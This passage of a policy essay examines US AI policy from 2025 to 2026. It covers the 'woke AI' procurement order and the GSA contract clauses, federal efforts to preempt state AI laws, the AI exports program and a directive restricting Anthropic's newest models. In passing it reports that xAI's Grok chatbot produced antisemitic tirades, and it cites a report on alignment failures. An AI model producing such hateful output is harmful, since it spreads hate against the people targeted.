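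The danger therefore lies more in how officials use the order than in its text. *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes a plausible case in which a chatbot's answer offends the administration and goes viral, and officials threaten the company's contracts until it changes the model. Such a threat could be unconstitutional, but a company might give in to avoid years of litigation. The Brennan Center also expects changes to spread beyond government, so that a student asking about climate change could get the same altered answers as a federal employee. That depends on whether companies build a separate version for agencies. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, suggested to NPR that some might release "anti-woke" chatbots with fewer safeguards to win federal business.

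### Bias that nobody put there on purpose

Turner Lee doubted that developers could produce an objective model. Models learn from online text that reflects historical and social prejudice, and developers build their own values into them. Systems for health care, lending or hiring also depend on distinguishing between people. She wanted the government to pay for more representative datasets and for research on finding and reducing bias. She feared that "sanitized training datasets" would give an artificial picture of people, and that foreign customers would not buy American products they did not trust.

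This is a good argument against the plan's talk of "objective truth", but it applies only partly to the order. The second principle prohibits judgments that developers encode intentionally, and prejudice absorbed from the internet is usually unintentional. Correcting that prejudice, however, is deliberate. A developer who reduces a model's tendency to link Black applicants with default, for example, is intervening on race, and an official could see the change as an improvement in accuracy or as DEI. The order does not settle whether developers who work against discrimination might lose federal contracts for being "too 'woke'", a question raised in the Brookings article.

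Aaron Klein and Jude Poirier were more sympathetic to the goal, calling it "laudable" that AI should be free from ideological bias, but they wrote that the plan neglects the discrimination of past decades that is "baked into" the data. They focused on credit, where the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), whose scores dominate American consumer lending, uses AI in its scoring algorithm. They doubted that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which they identified as FICO's federal regulator, could oversee AI's part in deciding who gets a loan, because the administration had "dismantled" the bureau. They praised the Federal Housing Finance Agency for allowing mortgage lenders to look beyond FICO scores.

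They suggested that racial bias in language models had probably contributed to 50 years of stagnation in Black homeownership. That cannot be right as written, because lenders have had such models for only a few of those years. Older discrimination in lending, which the models can learn from, is a better explanation. Their main point still holds, and it reveals a gap in the order, which covers language models that agencies buy and so does nothing about a private lender's credit scores.

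Chinasa T. Okolo, who wrote about research training in the roundup, questioned the complaint behind the order. She told NPR that critics often blame a model when it "doesn't align with someone's respective viewpoint", and that some people regard basic scientific facts as left-leaning. NPR's reporting partly supports her. NPR reported that some studies had found left-of-center answers to policy questions, but that scholars saw no proof that any major chatbot was designed to censor conservatives. Gemini's images of ethnically diverse Vikings are a counterexample to her first comment, since Google accepted that the model was at fault.

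### From the order to the contracts

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying rules. Two weeks later, Hickok (2026) complained in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that enforcement was too weak, nearly the opposite of the complaint in the Brookings article. Vendors could evaluate themselves, and agencies had to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most big developers already had contracts.

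Hickok's main example was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Grok had produced antisemitic tirades in July 2025, days before the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. A coalition that included Hickok's organization told OMB that buying Grok violated the order. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had told senators that the penalties for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". But Hickok found that the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use. If the administration enforces the order only against models whose political slant it dislikes, the First Amendment case against it will be much stronger.

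The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had to turn the principles into contract language. It published a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March, revised it in June and announced a final version on 28 September. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final text.

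| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the principles | Ensure the principles | "Reasonable efforts" toward accurate, objective answers |
| Ideology | No "dogmas", with DEI as the example | No "ideological dogma"; DEI not named | Ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" removed |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Contractor liable, no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

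The March draft was in some ways stricter than the order. It dropped the order's exception for judgments that users prompt or can see. It also would have barred systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", overriding the kind of company decision Friedler defended. GSA removed that provision in June.

Both drafts lend some support to the Brookings article's claim that small firms would suffer most, because they made the contractor answer for its AI supplier, and a small reseller has little power over a large developer. But big companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, also had serious complaints about the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final clause asks contractors to use "best efforts" to vet their subcontractors.

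In Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the final clause and said the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Her assessment supports the complaint about vagueness more than the prediction of censorship, because GSA responded to the difficulty by demanding less. Some uncertainty remains, however. The government can still ask for documents tied to the Unbiased AI Principles, suspend a model's use at any time and test it for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she did not know what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thought an official could still pressure a vendor, but that the final clause left less room for political abuse than the drafts.

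Inside Government Contracts reported that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It applies when the government buys a language model, or a product that has one as a material feature, and government data passes through it. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to extend the clause to its main schedule of contracts on 6 November and begin formal rulemaking later.

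The Pentagon's head of contracting policy then sent acquisition leaders a memo on buying AI in line with the two principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The Brennan Center had expected the department to have an outsize influence on the order because it spends more on AI than any other agency. The memo suggests that the Pentagon does not think the national security exemption covers everything it buys.

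## State AI laws and AI exports, from August 2025 to 2026

The "woke AI" order uses federal contracts to influence AI companies. The plan also proposed using federal funding to influence states, on the grounds that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether through federal or state rules.

### The plan's two levers

The plan asks the White House budget office to work with agencies that award AI-related money to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit its funding if its rules might make the money less effective. It also asks the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to evaluate whether state AI laws interfere with its duties and powers under the Communications Act of 1934. AGORA's copy of the plan also includes a promise not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The plan defines neither "prudent"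 nor "burdensome", its word for the laws it opposes.

None of the 14 contributions to the roundup discusses these proposals, although Signé and Wheeler both wrote about oversight. Both proposals looked weak in July 2025. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had trouble identifying any significant AI-related federal funding that went to states, so states seemed to have little to lose. It also thought the plan hinted that the FCC could override some state laws under section 253 of the Communications Act. But that section concerns state rules that keep companies from providing telecommunications services, and most AI products don't fall into that category.

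### Brookings on a patchwork of state laws

Before the Action Plan, Brookings scholars Turner Lee and Chijioke (2023) had already warned in *Why states and localities are acting on AI* that it would "not be productive" for the country to end up with "50 different sets of rules". They wrote that companies would not want one algorithm for Texas and another for New York. But they blamed Congress for failing to legislate, and expected states to keep acting until it did.

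In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill, without first agreeing on national rules. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) argues that Congress should set national standards, but that a blanket ban in the meantime would halt state oversight of privacy and civil rights.

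The bill's definition of AI supports that concern. It included any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". The ban could have applied to a state law on fairness in credit scoring, even if the scoring system did not use chatbots or other recent AI.

Supporters weakened the moratorium to try to save it. According to LawAI, they renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, exempted general laws not specific to AI, and tied it to new federal broadband money. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it, about three weeks before the plan came out.

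In August, *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) counted 260 AI measures that state legislators had introduced that year. Democrats had introduced 173, Republicans 84, and three were bipartisan. Only 22 of the 260 had passed by 27 June. The most common subject was sexual images made or shared without consent and child sexual abuse material, but none of those 53 bills had become law. Six of the 13 employment bills had been enacted.

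The study describes the FCC's role as monitoring the impact of state laws. The plan's request is narrower and concerns only interference with the commission's own work. Dawson and his co-authors also correctly predicted that the fight over a moratorium was "just beginning" and that states would keep legislating.

### Turner Lee and the case for a pause

On 17 September 2025, Turner Lee testified to a House subcommittee in her individual capacity. Another witness was Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group with more than 1,200 member companies. Fabrizio wanted a ten-year pause in the enforcement of state and local AI laws, according to the hearing transcript, *Shaping Tomorrow* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2025). She said state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year, many of them conflicting, and that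 this patchwork was "crippling" for a start-up or small business. A pause would give Congress time to write a federal framework that preempted, or displaced, state law.

In *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, Turner Lee (2025) replied that states had "stepped in to fill the gap" left by weaker federal protection. She cited more than 100 measures that 38 states had enacted since January. Her number is much higher than the 22 in the August study because she used another organization's count, and the organizations that track AI bills disagree about what qualifies as one.

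Even the higher number weakens Fabrizio's argument, because companies only have to obey bills that become law, and only about a tenth of her thousand would have. She had a better point about small firms, which make up more than 80% of her group's members and have fewer employees to share the cost of compliance. But that is a better argument for a single federal standard than for ten years without state enforcement, during which Congress might still not agree on a standard.

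Turner Lee's best evidence was that both Republican and Democratic officials had acted against harmful uses of AI. Massachusetts had reached a $2.5 million settlement with a student-loan company over automated lending decisions that allegedly hurt Black, Hispanic and noncitizen students. Texas had settled with a health-care AI company accused of deceptive claims, though Turner Lee's testimony mistakenly called this a settlement with hospitals. These cases show that state enforcement can be useful, but they are weaker evidence for new AI laws, because both attorneys general relied on existing consumer protections, which the final version of the moratorium would largely have left in place.

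She also criticized the plan's use of federal funding to influence state AI laws. She said the "vague wording" about burdensome regulation could discourage state consumer protection, and she urged Congress to reconsider this "invasive form of government control". She did not mention the plan's promise to respect prudent laws, but that promise would do little to reassure a cautious legislator, since federal officials would decide which laws were prudent.

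The two witnesses differed on the moratorium, but both wanted Congress to act on data privacy, and neither defended 50 sets of state rules as ideal. They disagreed about who should protect consumers until Congress acts.

### The order of December 2025

Congress also declined to put preemption in the annual defense bill, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026). On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", not "50 discordant State ones", a phrase quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group. Turner Lee and Chijioke had made a similar complaint about the patchwork of state laws in 2023, but they wanted federal protections to replace it.

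The order strengthened the plan's approach in two ways. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, which the plan had not proposed. It also threatened to withhold states' money from a large broadband program, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the government no longer had to find grants specifically for AI to put financial pressure on states. That made Turner Lee's warning about a chilling effect more plausible than it had been in September.

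The Commerce Department was to list problematic state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law might override state rules on AI outputs. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation* notes that the final order included exceptions for child safety, some data-center laws, and states' own purchase and use of AI.

Like other executive orders, this one does not itself cancel any state law, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). The task force must persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. LawAI points out that Congress could preempt some state laws by statute.

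Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave the most direct Brookings response at the end of *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, a study of state legislation. They wrote that the order "consolidates AI authority at the federal level" and constrains state rules. This overstates the order's legal force, though they also said it was too early to judge its effect.

In their own research, they examined 385 state AI bills introduced by October 2025 to find which combinations of conditions went with high or low legislative activity. Richer, more Democratic states with younger populations introduced more bills. They concluded that some states lacked the money and expertise to legislate, while others opposed regulation on principle. They suggested policies suited to each state's circumstances as a possible alternative to banning state laws. Their method can identify patterns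 across states, but it cannot show that a state's politics or income caused its legislation.

An attack on state laws would not necessarily hurt mainly Democratic states, despite the pattern in the bills introduced. By June 2025, New York had introduced the most AI bills, but Texas had passed the most. The near-unanimous Senate vote also shows that many Republicans did not want to give up their states' powers.

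In a follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found that bills on "responsible governance" were the most likely to pass. States had enacted 44 of 114, or 38.6%, compared with 15.5% of bills on transparency and trust. The researchers think many of the successful bills set up oversight of government operations, which draws little ideological resistance. If so, the December order's carve-outs may protect some of the laws that states find easiest to pass.

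The administration was slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January 2026, but the Washington Legal Foundation found that no other agency had met its deadline. In June, the Commerce Department still had not published its list of state laws. States kept passing AI laws despite the pressure. More than half of them had together enacted over 100 new ones by 1 July, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

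In a framework published in March 2026, the White House urged Congress to preempt state AI laws and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. The proposal would have displaced state laws that impose an "undue burden", which Just Security pointed out has no established meaning in preemption law. Courts would have had to decide which laws survived, so the proposal could have replaced one kind of uncertainty with another. When a bipartisan draft appeared in the House in June, leading members of both parties attacked it.

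Some supporters of preemption have since proposed a shorter term. Weinberg writes in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that the preemption clause in the proposed Great American AI Act would last three years rather than ten. He still opposes it because he thinks states working in parallel will find better rules than a single regulator would.

By early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The Brookings writers who wanted national standards without a ban on state protections would find more to like in these bills than in the moratorium.

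### Selling the whole stack

The administration has even less power over foreign governments than over states, so its export policy relies on finance and persuasion. In the export order, Executive Order 14320, Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. It works in four steps:

1. The department invites proposals from groups of companies, which have up to 90 days to apply.
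2. Each group offers a "full-stack" package, with every layer from computing hardware and cloud services to applications for uses such as education or farming. It also names target countries, explains who would build, own and run the data centers, and lists the federal help it wants.
3. The Commerce Secretary consults the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the White House science office, and then selects "priority AI export packages".
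4. A group chaired by the Secretary of State coordinates support, which can include loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

The order sets no budget and no criteria for choosing between eligible proposals. Packages must comply with export controls. The hardware need not be American-made, though applicants must describe how much of it is.

In the Brookings roundup, Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, agreed that America had a lot to sell and that friendly countries should hesitate to rely on Chinese systems controlled by the Communist Party. But he thought this "all-or-nothing sales pitch" would make foreign governments more worried about depending on the United States. Many of them wanted to buy some American technology while developing their own in areas where they were strong.

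"All-or-nothing" describes what the program offers better than it describes the legal terms. A consortium must offer every layer to qualify, but the order does not require customers to buy them all. American companies can still sell chips or models separately without the program's help, and a foreign partner could own the data centers. But the special financing is aimed at packages that include American models, even if a country wants American chips for its own models. The order also requires the State Department to analyze foreign regulations that make American products less competitive, which could add to the suspicion.

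### The Anthropic directive

The administration had directed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to its newest systems, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argued on 1 July that the government had "set fire to its own strategy" because it could hardly sell the full American AI stack while refusing to supply the best models.

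He cited Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technology sovereignty, who called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. He also reported that 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. Diplomats had already complained to him that Project Glasswing, a pre-release review of Mythos, was at first open only to American participants.

The episode reminded Kerry of 2013, when he ran the Commerce Department and Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance. Press reports wrongly claimed that the National Security Agency was tapping directly into internet companies' servers. President Barack Obama then reassured Americans that the program did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. European customers looked for other suppliers, and German Chancellor Angela Merkel called for a European internet. Kerry pushed the White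 House to consider the commercial damage as well as national security. The administration later declassified many documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but distrust lasted. The EU's top court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

The comparison is a good warning about commercial damage. In both cases, officials concentrated on security and treated allies as outsiders, and American companies stood to lose business. But the remedies differ, because publishing more about surveillance could correct a false story about the companies' servers, whereas a customer who has lost access to a model already knows what happened and would want assurance that the government will not do it again.

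Kerry's 2026 evidence does not show that his prediction about the export order came true. Virkkunen was reacting to the directive, and her word "another" implies that Europe already had reasons for concern. The count of sovereign AI projects is even harder to interpret, because governments were investing in them before the order, as Turner Lee noted in her testimony. Kerry also lists supply chains, competitiveness and long-standing distrust of American technology among their motives. His article mentions the exports program but cites no package sold under it, so it cannot show how buyers responded to the full-stack offer.

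The directive strengthens the reasoning behind his prediction. A country that buys its chips, cloud services and models from the United States takes a larger risk if Washington may withdraw one of them without warning. The order's full-stack offer and the directive's cutoff could therefore worsen each other's effects, even though the order was meant to expand access and the directive restricted it.

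The administration had also softened how it promoted AI exports before the cutoff. At a summit in India in February 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios offered to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy". Twenty-four governments joined the Pax Silica declaration on secure AI supply chains, which included plans to cooperate on parts of the technology. Kerry welcomed both steps, which are closer than the export order to the balance he had asked for in 2025.

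At least one foreign government had access to Mythos 5 soon after the cutoff. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test on the model in July 2026, according to its report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Kerry had expected the cutoff to do harm "even as a short-term measure", because a brief interruption can still persuade customers to look for a second supplier.

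He blamed the cutoff partly on the lack of a settled American policy. Within a few weeks, he wrote, the administration had gone from opposing all AI regulation to a voluntary review of new models, and then to withholding the most advanced ones. He wanted Congress to set up and fund an orderly review process, require reasonable care from companies that build or use consequential AI systems, and pass rules on privacy and transparency. He also wanted the government to work with allies on safety reviews, including those of the most advanced models.

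An orderly review would make sudden decisions less likely, and joint testing would give allies some warning. But most of Kerry's proposals regulate companies, while the foreign customers in his article lost access because of a US government decision. To reassure them, Congress would also have to limit when officials can cut off a model that a company is willing to sell, and Kerry did not propose such a limit.
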